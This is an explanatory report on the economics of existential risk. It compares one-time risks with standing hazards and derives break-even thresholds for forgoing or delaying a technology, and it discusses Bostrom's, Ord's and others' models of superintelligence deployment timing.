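# One-time risk or standing hazard: how the shape of danger changes the value of forgoing a technology

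## The choice to forgo a technology and two ways it can be dangerous

Forgoing a technology, which some writers call relinquishment, means deciding never to develop or use it. It differs from delaying a technology, where a society still intends to have it but waits for a safer moment. The best-known appeals to hold technology back are more modest. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites the Club of Rome's 1972 report on the limits to growth and the 2023 calls to pause AI development as examples of the wish to slow development for the sake of survival. Forgoing a technology gives up every benefit it would ever have brought, so only a very large danger could justify it. How large the danger must be is a question partly for longtermist ethics, which studies what people today owe to the very distant future, and partly for the economics of catastrophe.

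Suppose biologists are close to being able to reprogram living cells at will. Within a generation, the technique could cure cancer, infections and most of what now kills people in old age. It could also kill everyone, and this might happen in two different ways.

The danger might lie in the first use. To treat the whole population, researchers would have to release a therapy that spreads by itself and that nobody can recall, and no test beforehand can establish that it is harmless. If it turns out to be harmless, the danger is over and people keep the benefits. Alternatively, the therapy might be safe but the know-how dangerous, because a laboratory that can reprogram a cell can also build a pathogen to which no one is immune. Some laboratory might do so, by accident or on purpose, in any year that the technique exists.

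In either situation, an expert could honestly tell the government that the technique has a 10% chance of killing everyone this century. But the government would make a serious mistake if it treated the two warnings alike, because on plausible numbers humanity's expected future is several hundred times longer in one situation than in the other.

The example is invented, but people have worried about technologies of this kind for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom held in *Existential Risks* (2002) that molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence bring both unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. The record of past inventions is not much help in judging such technologies, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog. Ord said that the benefits of technology as a whole have far exceeded its everyday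 risks, but that rapid technological progress is still too recent for anyone to know how bad its once-in-a-century outcomes can be.

### The terms of the choice

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of future value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use nearly the same definition. Ord's is somewhat wider. The examples he gave Fitch included a collapse after which people live as foragers forever, and a world in which a totalitarian regime has enslaved humanity. The difference matters a little because the arithmetic sets the value of everything after the catastrophe at zero. A permanent world of foragers would presumably be worth something, so it fits this report's definition only if that value is negligible compared with what humanity lost.

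Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 90% chance of a future worth 100 units and a 10% chance of nothing have an expected value of 90 units. If every century of civilisation is worth the same, the expected value of a future is the value of one century multiplied by the expected number of centuries. Much of the problem is then working out how long humanity can expect to last.

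Three quantities describe the danger. The one-time risk, $p$, is the probability that introducing the technology causes an existential catastrophe. Humanity faces this risk only once. The standing hazard, $h$, is the rate of catastrophe per century that the technology adds for as long as it exists. The background hazard, $b$, is the rate of catastrophe per century that remains if society forgoes the technology. In the example of the reprogrammed cells, $p$ is the risk from the self-spreading therapy and $h$ is the hazard from the know-how in the laboratories. Asteroids and supervolcanoes contribute to $b$ either way.

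Other technologies also contribute to $b$. Ord told Fitch that the risks humanity poses to itself first exceeded the natural ones with the atomic bomb, and a society that gives up cell reprogramming still has atomic bombs. A value of $b$ that counts only natural hazards therefore makes forgoing look safer than it probably is.

### State risks and step risks

The distinction between dangers that come once and dangers that persist appears to have originated in chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective-altruism movement. Bostrom called the first kind "step risk" and the second "state risk". The idea had already come up in talks, and the entry cites Nick Beckstead's *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013), a presentation at a weekend meeting of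 the Centre for Effective Altruism. Ord took up the distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020), replacing "step risk" with "transition risk".

A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent there. An asteroid strike is the standard example. Unless someone deflects it, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition. It arises only when the move begins, and its total does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The EA Forum entry names AI as perhaps the clearest example. "Standing hazard" and "one-time risk" express state risk and step risk as quantities that can go into a calculation.

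Bostrom and Ord drew the distinction mainly to address questions of timing. Every year in a dangerous state adds risk, which is a reason to leave it quickly. With a step, there is no general presumption in favour of hurrying or waiting. Bostrom applies this in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, where he argues that fast progress in computer hardware is undesirable. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes, explains that he holds this view largely because he judges the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk of building it.

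In the same notes, Kenzi Amodei disagreed, starting from the fact that nobody has seen signs of an alien civilisation. Something must stop nearly all civilisations from spreading through space. If that obstacle still lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway AI, because an AI that colonised the galaxy would be as visible as a civilisation that did. Other dangers, particularly those that come before AI, would then deserve more weight. The argument depends on a disputed way of reasoning from humanity's own existence, and it may prove little. If it holds, though, $b$ is larger than Bostrom supposed, which weakens the case for forgoing any new technology.

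The literature on timing has only touched on the separate question of whether to take a step at all. One of the few direct remarks is in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a blog post by Anders Sandberg (2017) on the mathematics of human species survival. Sandberg suggested that humanity may want to indefinitely put off a one-time danger that leaves the standing hazards unchanged. He added that a risky step that lowers the standing hazards is worth taking early, provided that haste does not make it riskier.

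Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the two kinds more sharply by what determines the rate of catastrophe. In their model of state risk, the rate depends on the level of technology a society has reached. In their model of transition risk, it depends on how fast the society is developing new technology. In slides with the same title as their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons as an example of state risk. Their examples of transition risk are a virology laboratory at the frontier of research and the building of an AI whose impact is unknown but immediate. If all development stopped tomorrow, transition risk would fall to zero, while state risk would continue at the same level every year.

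The test also shows that whether a risk is natural or human-made is a poor guide to whether it recurs. Nuclear weapons are human-made, but the danger from them did not end with the first successful detonation in 1945. This weakens the inference in the EA Forum entry that most of the danger must come from transitions because natural risks tend to be state risks, human-made risks tend to be step risks, and human-made risks are the larger share of the total.

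A technology can pose both kinds of danger. Cell reprogramming might carry a risk at its release and a continuing hazard afterward, so that both $p$ and $h$ are above zero. One-time risks can also come in a series. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a model by the economist Charles Jones in which developing new technology resembles Russian roulette, with some chance of catastrophe at each experiment. A society that takes ten such steps, each with a 10% risk, has a 35% chance of surviving all ten. If the steps keep coming and do not get safer, the series behaves like a standing hazard. Anyone who treats the danger of a technology as one-time therefore also assumes that using it does not commit humanity to a series of similar risks.

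### Why "10% this century" is ambiguous

Estimates of existential risk usually give a probability over a fixed period. The most famous is Ord's in *The Precipice*, one in six over the next hundred years. Such an estimate is enough for someone who cares only about that period, but a decision about the whole future also depends on what happens afterwards, when nearly all of the value may lie.

Sandberg uses the survival curve for this problem, which plots the probability that humanity still exists at each future date. A constant hazard makes the curve decline exponentially, while a one-time risk makes it drop by a fixed proportion at a single date and then continue as before. The expected length of the future is the area under the curve, which for a constant hazard is 1 divided by the hazard rate.

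Take a background hazard of 1 in 8,700 per century, which corresponds to a published upper estimate of the natural risk of extinction. If society forgoes the technology and nothing else threatens it, it can expect 8,700 more centuries. If it uses the technology and faces a 10% risk once, at the start, the whole curve sits at nine-tenths of its former height, and the expected future is

$$0.9 \times 8{,}700 = 7{,}830 \text{ centuries.}$$

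If the technology instead adds a hazard of 0.1 per century that never ends, the two rates add up, and the expected future is

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 1/8{,}700} \approx 10 \text{ centuries.}$$

The survival probabilities show where the two futures part.

| | Survives 1 century | Survives 10 centuries | Survives 100 centuries | Expected centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society forgoes the technology | 99.99% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 8,700 |
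| Society uses it, one-time risk of 10% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 7,830 |
| Society uses it, standing hazard of 0.1 per century | 90.5% | 36.7% | 0.004% | 10 |

After one century, the two dangerous futures are almost equally likely to have ended in extinction. The standing hazard is slightly less dangerous over that period, because a rate of 0.1 per century gives a probability of about 9.5%, compared with 10% for the one-time risk. (A rate of about 0.105 would give exactly 10% and shorten the expected future to nine and a half centuries, but this changes nothing important.) After a hundred centuries, humanity has an 89% chance of being alive under the one-time risk and roughly a 1 in 22,000 chance under the standing hazard.

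Observing the first century would do little to show which case is the real one. Sandberg notes that when nobody knows the date of a one-time danger, the sudden drop in the curve becomes a gradual decline of the same total size. During that decline, the danger looks much like a standing hazard. The headline figure is compatible with both views, so people who disagree about the kind of danger they face have to argue from how the technology works and what would follow its arrival.

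Cumulative risk, the hazard rate summed over all future time, makes the contrast exact. If it totals $X$, the probability of surviving forever is $e^{-X}$. A one-time risk of 10% adds about 0.105 to $X$, while a standing hazard of 0.1 per century adds 0.1 every century without limit. Any constant hazard, however small, therefore makes $X$ infinite and eventual catastrophe certain. This includes the background hazard, so on these numbers forgoing the technology gives a long future but not an endless one. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, long-run survival is possible only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero. Ord doesn't mean his own figure as a rate that continues forever. He described the present era to Fitch as "a uniquely dangerous span in humanity's journey", with a safer period after it. Whether this "time of perils" idea is true is a separate question from whether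 his estimate for this century is right.

Forgoing the technology gives more centuries in every column of the table, but the table doesn't account for how good those centuries are. The reason to use the technology is that it would make each century better. The value ratio, $k$, is the value of a century with the technology divided by the value of a century without it. For any given ratio, the break-even risk is the level of danger at which using and forgoing the technology have equal expected value.

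This comparison assumes that a society should maximise expected value and that a good century counts the same whenever it occurs. Ord defends the second assumption, saying that future people count no less than people alive today. Many economists would instead discount the far future, and then most of those 7,830 centuries count for very little. Leaving discounting out at first makes the difference between a one-time risk and a standing hazard easier to see. Discounting can come later, along with doubts about whether expected value is the right guide when the stakes are this high. With or without discounting, a society that might use cell reprogramming or a similar technology has to decide how much risk would justify giving it up for good, and it may not know whether the danger would come once or last as long as the technology does.

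## How the break-even risk is calculated and why the two models disagree

Let $u$ be the value of one century without the technology, and suppose that every such century is worth the same. If society forgoes the technology, the chance that humanity still exists after $t$ centuries is $e^{-bt}$. Adding up the value of all future time, weighted by the chance of reaching it, gives

$$V_{\text{forgo}} = \int_0^\infty u\,e^{-bt}\,dt = \frac{u}{b}.$$

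If society uses the technology, humanity first has to survive the introduction, which it does with probability $1-p$. From then on each century is worth $ku$ and the total hazard is $b+h$, so

$$V_{\text{use}} = (1-p)\int_0^\infty ku\,e^{-(b+h)t}\,dt = \frac{(1-p)\,k\,u}{b+h}.$$

Both expressions assume that the hazards never change and that nothing after an existential catastrophe has any value. Apart from the continuous time, this is the usual way to value a future that might end. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives the general version, which weights each period's value by the chance of surviving that long. The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses the special case of a constant risk $r$ per century, for which the future is worth $(1-r)/r$ centuries. Thorstad's formula counts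 a century only if humanity reaches the end of it, so a 20% risk gives a future worth four centuries, while the continuous version gives about four and a half. At low hazards, this half-century difference doesn't matter in practice.

Using and forgoing the technology are equally good when the two values are equal. The $u$ cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{(1-p)\,k}{b+h} = \frac{1}{b}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p^*(h) = 1 - \frac{1 + h/b}{k}.$$

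This is the highest one-time risk worth taking for a technology that also carries a standing hazard $h$. If there is no standing hazard, it becomes

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

If instead the introduction is perfectly safe, then $p = 0$ and the highest tolerable standing hazard is

$$h^* = (k-1)\,b.$$

If $k = 10$, the technology makes every century ten times as good. A one-time risk of 90% then breaks even, because it leaves a one-in-ten chance of a future worth ten times as much. A standing hazard of $9b$, added to the existing hazard $b$, also breaks even, because humanity can expect to last a tenth as long at ten times the value per century. The break-even combinations of the two risks lie on a straight line between these extremes, so a technology with half the tolerable standing hazard can carry only half the tolerable one-time risk, or 45%.

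The same formula has turned up in work on a different question. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks whether launching a superintelligent AI would lengthen the lives of people who are already alive. He supposes that they have 40 more years on average without it and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. A launch with probability $x$ of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if $(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40$, which means any risk below about 97%. His general condition is

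$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0},$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch and $q_0$ and $q_1$ measure the quality of life. Writing $b$ for $m_0$, $b+h$ for $m_1$ and $k$ for $q_1/q_0$ turns it into the equation for $p^*(h)$.

In Bostrom's example the technology lowers the death rate, so $h$ is negative. This is why the break-even risk is as high as 97%, even before he assumes any improvement in the quality of life. That threshold is for the life expectancy of existing people, and he leaves future generations out of that paper. The formula also covers technologies that protect against other dangers. If a technology halved the background hazard and did nothing else, a one-time risk of up to 50% would be worth taking.

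These thresholds all compare using the technology now with never using it. If society can also wait, it should often accept much less risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers a system that would end the background risk if it worked, and that becomes safer to deploy each year. As long as the background risk stays above some minimum, any gamble is better than waiting forever, because waiting forever means certain extinction. But in this model, society should still wait as long as another year of safety work would improve the odds of survival by more than the background risk reduces them. If the danger of deployment falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, that means waiting until the danger is down to about 1%. A high $p^*$ is therefore a reason not to give up a technology for good, but using it today may still be a mistake.

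### A figure for the background hazard

To get from the formulas to numbers, $b$ needs a value. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, derived one from the length of time that humans have already survived. If the yearly rate of extinction is $\mu$, the chance of surviving $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$, so a long record of survival counts against high rates. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old. The rate at which such a record would have had only a one-in-ten chance is

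$$\mu = \frac{\ln 10}{2{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{870{,}000} \text{ per year},$$

or 1 in 8,700 per century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the same bound for natural risk.

This figure is a fairly uncertain upper bound. If we count only the 200,000 years for which anatomically modern humans have certainly existed, the bound is 1 in 87,000 per year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also rule out rates above 1 in 14,000 per year with near certainty, because at that rate humans would have had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long. The tightest bound depends on assuming that *Homo sapiens* shares the extinction rate of the whole genus, although *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis* have both died out. Their highest estimate for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is about 1 in 560,000 per year, slightly above the tightest bound. Other mammal estimates are well below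 it, and a large population spread over the whole planet should make humans safer than a typical mammal.

Survivorship bias is a more fundamental worry. Only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can study its own record, so perhaps every such species finds a long one, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this and found that the bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two if science depends on a single lucky step that might come at any time. In a very dangerous world, the few species that develop science do so quickly, so they would find a short record. The bias becomes severe only if science almost inevitably takes something like 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

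So 1 in 8,700 per century is a reasonable figure for illustration, but it covers only natural hazards. Including the technologies society already has would raise $b$, possibly by a lot. The break-even figures from here on are this report's own calculations, based on the 1 in 8,700 figure.

For $k = 10$, the break-even one-time risk is 90%. The break-even standing hazard is $9/8{,}700$, or about 0.1% per century. With the looser bounds on $b$, it rises to about 1% and 6% per century, while the break-even one-time risk stays at 90%.

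### Why a longer future pulls the two thresholds apart

The background hazard doesn't appear in $p^* = 1 - 1/k$. A one-time risk of 90% reduces the expected future by nine-tenths, whether that future is a thousand centuries or a million. Making the future longer raises the value of both options by the same factor, so it doesn't change which one is better.

A standing hazard limits how long humanity can expect to survive. Under a hazard of 0.1 per century, it can expect about ten centuries, and it makes almost no difference whether it could otherwise have expected a thousand or a million. The longer the future without the technology, the larger the share that the hazard destroys, so the tolerable hazard shrinks in proportion to $b$. If there were no background hazard, forgoing the technology would have infinite value, and no finite $k$ could justify even the smallest permanent hazard.

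The cell-reprogramming example shows how far apart the two models are. Turning the formula around gives the value ratio that would make the technology worth using:

$$k > \frac{1 + h/b}{1-p}.$$

Each century has to become at least 11% better to offset a one-time risk of 10%, but at least 871 times better to offset a standing hazard of 0.1 per century. A cure for cancer and most other diseases would plausibly make life 11% better, but it is hard to believe it would make life 871 times better.

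The difference between the two kinds of danger is easy to miss in informal arguments about existential risk. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, describes the "trivial model" (Ord's term), in which the value of the future is $(1-R)A$, where $A$ is the value of humanity reaching its full potential and $R$ is the total risk of never getting there. Mathematically, $R$ is a one-time risk. Sittler warns that people may slip into using this century's risk in place of $R$. The substitution is harmless if the danger ends after this century, but if the danger continues at the same rate, $R$ is close to 100% whatever this century's risk is.

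So far every century has had the same value. If centuries become more valuable over time with or without the technology, a standing hazard looks even worse. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, includes a model in which people eventually settle other star systems, and the potential value of civilisation grows with the cube of time as they reach more resources. When value grows like this, the expected value of the future is proportional to $1/(b+h)^4$, because the hazard now cuts off the best centuries. The break-even standing hazard becomes

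$$h^* = \left(k^{1/4} - 1\right) b,$$

which for $k = 10$ is about 0.009% per century, less than a tenth of the earlier figure. The break-even one-time risk is still 90%.

Under a constant hazard, the expected value of the future could in principle be infinite, but only if value grew exponentially and outpaced the hazard. Muñoz Morán shows that when value grows as any fixed power of time, the expected total stays finite unless the risk eventually falls to zero. Sittler points out that current physics rules out exponential growth forever, and that an expanding civilisation could achieve cubic growth at best.

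### Gains that arrive late

The delay before the gain arrives matters more than its size. An advocate of the technology might argue that $k = 10$ is far too low, because if the technology eventually allows humanity to settle the galaxy, later centuries might be worth a million times as much as one on Earth. But those centuries are a long way off.

Suppose that the technology changes nothing at first, and that after a delay of $L$ centuries each century is worth $k$ times as much. (A sudden jump is cruder than Tarsney's gradual growth, but much easier to follow.) A society that forgoes the technology never gets the gain. The value of using it, once its introduction has gone safely, is the value of ordinary centuries plus the extra value after the delay:

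$$V_{\text{use}} = \int_0^\infty u\,e^{-(b+h)t}\,dt + \int_L^\infty (k-1)\,u\,e^{-(b+h)t}\,dt = \frac{u}{b+h}\left[1 + (k-1)\,e^{-(b+h)L}\right].$$

The factor $e^{-(b+h)L}$ is the chance of surviving long enough to receive the gain. In this example, $k$ is one million and $L$ is one million years, or 10,000 centuries.

If the danger is one-time, $h$ is zero, and humanity has a 32% chance of surviving natural hazards for a million years. The expected future with the technology is then worth about 317,000 times the future without it. Society should accept any one-time risk up to

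$$p^* = 1 - \frac{1}{317{,}000} \approx 99.9997\%.$$

If the danger is standing, the break-even hazard solves

$$\frac{b+h}{b} = 1 + (k-1)\,e^{-(b+h)L}.$$

This has no neat solution, but numerically $h^*$ is about 0.00105 per century, again about 0.1%. This is practically the same as for a technology that makes life ten times better immediately.

The stakes have so little effect because they multiply the value of the future, whereas the hazard reduces it exponentially. At the break-even hazard, humanity's chance of ever reaching the gain is only about 1 in 110,000. Raising $k$ from a million to ten million would raise the tolerable hazard from 0.105% to 0.126% per century, and a $k$ of a trillion would raise it only to about 0.23%. Even very small hazards add up over long periods. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a post on the EA Forum, gives the example of a 0.001%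 risk of extinction every thousand years, which leaves a 0.0045% chance of surviving for a billion years.

The two examples closely match, at 0.1% per century, only because of the numbers chosen. If the millionfold gain came after 10,000 years, the tolerable hazard would be about 0.07 per century, and after 1,000 years it would be about 0.54. With no delay, the simple formula $(k-1)b$ applies again and gives 115 per century, a hazard under which humanity could expect to last about ten months. Someone who expects an enormous gain soon can therefore accept a large standing hazard, but if the gain is distant, the hazard has to be tiny however large the gain is.

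A distant gain also justifies an extreme one-time risk only if the world is otherwise very safe. The 99.9997% figure requires humanity to have a good chance of lasting a million years after the gamble. If the background hazard were 1 in 87,000 per year, the break-even one-time risk would fall to about 91%. At 1 in 14,000 per year it would be practically zero, because humanity would almost certainly be gone before the gain arrived. A constant discount rate has the same effect, because it enters the formula exactly as an extra background hazard would.

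### A hazard that eventually ends

One-time and permanent dangers are the two ends of a range. A technology might be dangerous for a few centuries, until people learn to control it, and safe from then on. Thorstad illustrates why duration matters with a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of surviving it and can then expect a long life. If it lasts a year, survival is practically impossible.

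Suppose, then, that the hazard $h$ lasts for $T$ centuries and disappears, that the introduction itself is safe, and that the gains begin at once. The value of using the technology has one part for the dangerous period and one for the time after it:

$$V_{\text{use}} = ku\left[\frac{1 - e^{-(b+h)T}}{b+h} + \frac{e^{-(b+h)T}}{b}\right].$$

Setting this equal to $u/b$ and solving for the exponential gives

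$$e^{-(b+h)T} = \frac{b}{h}\left(\frac{1+h/b}{k} - 1\right).$$

When $k$ is well below $1 + h/b$, the right-hand side is close to $1/k$. In the cases of interest $b$ is also negligible next to $h$, so the longest tolerable period is approximately

$$T^* \approx \frac{\ln k}{h}.$$

For $k = 10$ and $h = 0.1$ per century, this is 23 centuries. The approximation gets worse as $k$ approaches $1 + h/b$, which is 871 here. At $k = 800$, it gives 67 centuries, while the exact equation gives 92. Once $k$ reaches 871, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so no value of $T$ satisfies the equation. Using the technology is then at least as good as forgoing it, even if the hazard is permanent.

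This result connects the two models through cumulative risk. A hazard of 0.1 per century for 23 centuries adds about 2.3 to the cumulative risk, and so does a one-time risk of 90%. Either way, humanity has a one-in-ten chance of surviving the added danger. It doesn't much matter whether the danger comes in a day or over two thousand years, as long as it ends reasonably soon compared with the rest of the future. Society can accept added cumulative risk up to about $\ln k$. A permanent hazard keeps adding to cumulative risk without ever reaching a final total, so it needs its own threshold.

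The table gives the break-even figures for several technologies, with $b$ at 1 in 8,700 per century. Each column covers only one kind of danger.

| Gain from the technology | Highest one-time risk | Highest permanent hazard, per century | Longest tolerable period for a hazard of 0.1 per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times, at once | 50% | 0.011% | 7 centuries |
| 10 times, at once | 90% | 0.10% | 23 centuries |
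| 100 times, at once | 99% | 1.1% | 47 centuries |
| 1 million times, at once | 99.9999% | a rate of 115 | no limit |
| 1 million times, after 1 million years | 99.9997% | 0.10% | 127 centuries |

The last row shows how much depends on whether the hazard ends. With a millionfold gain a million years away, society could accept a hazard of 0.1 per century for 127 centuries, even though humanity would have roughly a 1 in 317,000 chance of surviving that period, but society could not accept a permanent hazard one-fiftieth as large.

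The result also depends on how low the hazard falls afterwards. Sittler considers a case where the risk of extinction is 10% per century for ten centuries and 0.1% per century from then on. Humanity can expect to last about 350 centuries, compared with nine if the risk had stayed at 10%. Even if each of those centuries were ten times as good as an ordinary one, together they would be worth only 3,500 ordinary centuries, less than the 8,700 that forgoing the technology is worth.

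The 23-century limit in the table applies only if the added hazard disappears completely. If it fell from 0.1 to 0.0001 per century instead, a society considering a tenfold gain could tolerate a dangerous period of about 17 centuries. If it fell only to 0.001 per century, the limit would be about thirty years.

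## The case for treating the danger as a one-time risk

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined a history that many planets might share. An intelligent species evolves and discovers science, which lets it save and take lives on a scale it never could before. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others perish. Ord opens the first chapter of *The Precipice* (2020) with this passage.

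The philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view for three decades (MacAskill, 2020, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*). In 1984, he called the next few centuries the most important in human history. In 2011, he wrote that if people act wisely in those centuries, humanity "will survive its most dangerous and decisive period", and that its descendants could then spread through the galaxy. MacAskill notes that Parfit's books assert this view without arguing for it. Parfit gave one reason in a 2015 talk, saying that settling other planets would protect humanity against many of the dangers that could end its history, such as a very large asteroid.

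In Ord's version of the argument, humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself but has hardly become wiser, and Ord thinks this gap is unsustainable. Within a few centuries, people will either learn to protect themselves or probably lose their long-term potential. If they succeed, humanity could last far longer than the roughly 200,000 years it has existed so far, because the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more.

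These writers claim that the danger ends within a few centuries, which is soon enough to treat it as a one-time risk. Ord calls the safe condition afterwards "existential security". According to the EA Forum post *What is existential security*, the yearly risk doesn't have to reach zero, but it must either keep falling or be extremely low and roughly stable. This standard is demanding, because a hazard of 1 in 870,000 per year, the upper estimate for natural extinction, would leave humanity practically no chance of lasting even 100 million years. Ord's long future therefore requires natural risks far below that estimate, or a civilisation that can protect itself against them.

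### Permanent stagnation as a catastrophe

People who hold the one-time view often deny that forgoing a dangerous technology is the safe choice, because they measure a catastrophe by the future humanity loses, and humanity can lose its future without dying out. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom compared humanity to a single person, for whom a terminal outcome could be death, permanent severe brain injury, or a lifetime in prison.

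In 2013, Bostrom listed permanent stagnation as one of four kinds of existential catastrophe. A stagnant civilisation may survive for a very long time, but its technology stays far below what is theoretically possible. The other three kinds are extinction, a technologically mature civilisation that is irredeemably flawed, and a civilisation that reaches technological maturity in good shape but is later ruined.

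The value ratio $k$ measures how bad stagnation would be. If the two futures are equally long, a society that forgoes the technology keeps $1/k$ of the value it could have had and loses $1 - 1/k$, which is also the break-even one-time risk. If the technology would make every century ten times as good, forgoing it forever loses 90% of the possible value. If it would make every century a million times as good, forgoing it loses 99.9999% of the possible value, and extinction would lose only another millionth of it. Someone who calls permanent forgoing "comparable to extinction" is therefore committed to accepting a very large one-time risk.

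Giving up a technology is comparable to extinction only if most later progress depends on it, as some people expect of superintelligent AI. A society without cell reprogramming would still have ordinary medicine and could still build spacecraft. The loss also has to be permanent, so a ban that a later generation can lift doesn't count.

### How much delay is worth

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with an apparent argument for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains about $10^{13}$ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every century of delay in settling them would lose $10^{23}$ potential lives, or more than ten trillion per second. With computer-simulated minds, the number would be far larger.

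Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. A delay would therefore lose only a tiny fraction of the future's value, whereas an existential catastrophe would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the future lasts at least a billion years, 1% of it is at least 10 million years.

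Later writers have often misused "astronomical waste" to mean the cost of never expanding at all. The EA Forum entry *Astronomical waste* suggests calling that cost "astronomical stakes" and keeping "astronomical waste" for the cost of delay. Forgoing a technology differs from delaying it in the same way. If humanity needs the technology to expand, a permanent ban loses nearly everything, while a hundred-year ban loses about a ten-millionth of a billion-year future. Because the stakes are so large, a permanent ban is very hard to justify, but a long delay for the sake of safety is easy to justify.

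However, Bostrom's exchange rate assumes that nothing else kills humanity while it waits. At the natural hazard of 1 in 870,000 per year, the chance of surviving a delay of 10 million years is about 1 in 100,000. A more realistic exchange rate has to set the safety gained against the risk of waiting. Suppose that a delay reduces the one-time risk from 10% to 9%, and that the value of the waiting period itself is negligible. The longest delay worth accepting is then

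$$D = \frac{\ln(0.91/0.90)}{b}.$$

With only natural hazards, $D$ is about 9,600 years. If nuclear weapons and other existing technologies raise the background hazard to 0.1% a year, $D$ falls to 11 years. A delay of several decades could then still be worthwhile, but only if it reduced the one-time risk by several percentage points.

### The 2026 model for people who are already alive

In 2003, Bostrom also pointed out that the conclusion changes for someone who cares only about existing people. Those people will die of old age if the technology arrives too late, so speed matters much more on this view. His 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence develops this "person-affecting" case in detail.

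Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that would otherwise be fatal. He argues that Russian roulette is a bad analogy because about 170,000 people die every day. The 97% limit in his simplest model assumes that a successful launch would bring medical advances that add 1,360 years of life expectancy. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

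The more useful model lets society wait while researchers make the system safer. Let $p_0$ be the risk if society launches today and $r$ the rate at which safety work reduces it. With $m_0$ and $m_1$ as the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}.$$

If the calculated best delay is negative, society should launch at once. The death rate before launch is 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life, so waiting carries a substantial risk of death. If the initial risk from launching is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is only eight months. If the initial risk is 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years. If safety work achieves nothing, the best choice in Bostrom's table is to launch immediately at a risk of 95% and never to launch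 at 99%.

These recommendations depend heavily on how people value later years of life. With a 3% annual discount rate and no safety progress, a 50% risk is too high to accept at any date. If life after the launch is twice as good, that risk becomes acceptable again at the same discount rate.

Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research speeds up once the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. In this version, he often finds it best to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it, a plan he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

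He left the impersonal case, which also counts future generations, for later work. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives a rough version of it, in which society waits until the risk has fallen to $b/(b+r)$, where $b$ and $r$ are annual rates. The table starts from a risk of 20%, which falls by a tenth each year.

| Whose future counts | Yearly risk of waiting | Best delay | Risk at launch |
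|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 2.5% chance of death for each person | 8 months | 19% |
| All generations, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year | 0.1% chance of extinction | 29 years | 0.9% |
| All generations, with natural hazards only | 1 in 870,000 chance of extinction | 93 years | 0.001% |

So people who agree completely about the technology can disagree by decades about when to use it. The last row optimistically assumes that safety keeps improving at the same rate for most of a century. But slower progress wouldn't favour an earlier launch here. If the risk fell by only 2% a year, the best delay would be about 400 years.

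Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. Giving such actors better safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, presumably because it could persuade them to launch sooner.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström criticizes the 2026 paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Replying to another critic, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view. The paper is therefore weak evidence for a longtermist about how much risk to take, but it does show why many people alive today might rationally refuse a delay that would be good for humanity as a whole.

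### When a delay becomes permanent

Delaying a technology is different in theory from giving it up, but in practice a delay can turn into a ban. Bostrom worries that a temporary moratorium on AI could become permanent, especially if it is international and strictly enforced, because development could not continue in any other country. A pause by a single company that is ahead of its competitors is much less likely to become permanent, because it ends when they catch up.

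He also describes how a pause could go on forever without anyone choosing that outcome. People tend to put off an unpleasant step when the day arrives, and they may do the same at every new date. Even perfectly consistent people could keep extending the pause. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, it will be in their interest to wait a few more decades, and by then other young and healthy people will be in charge.

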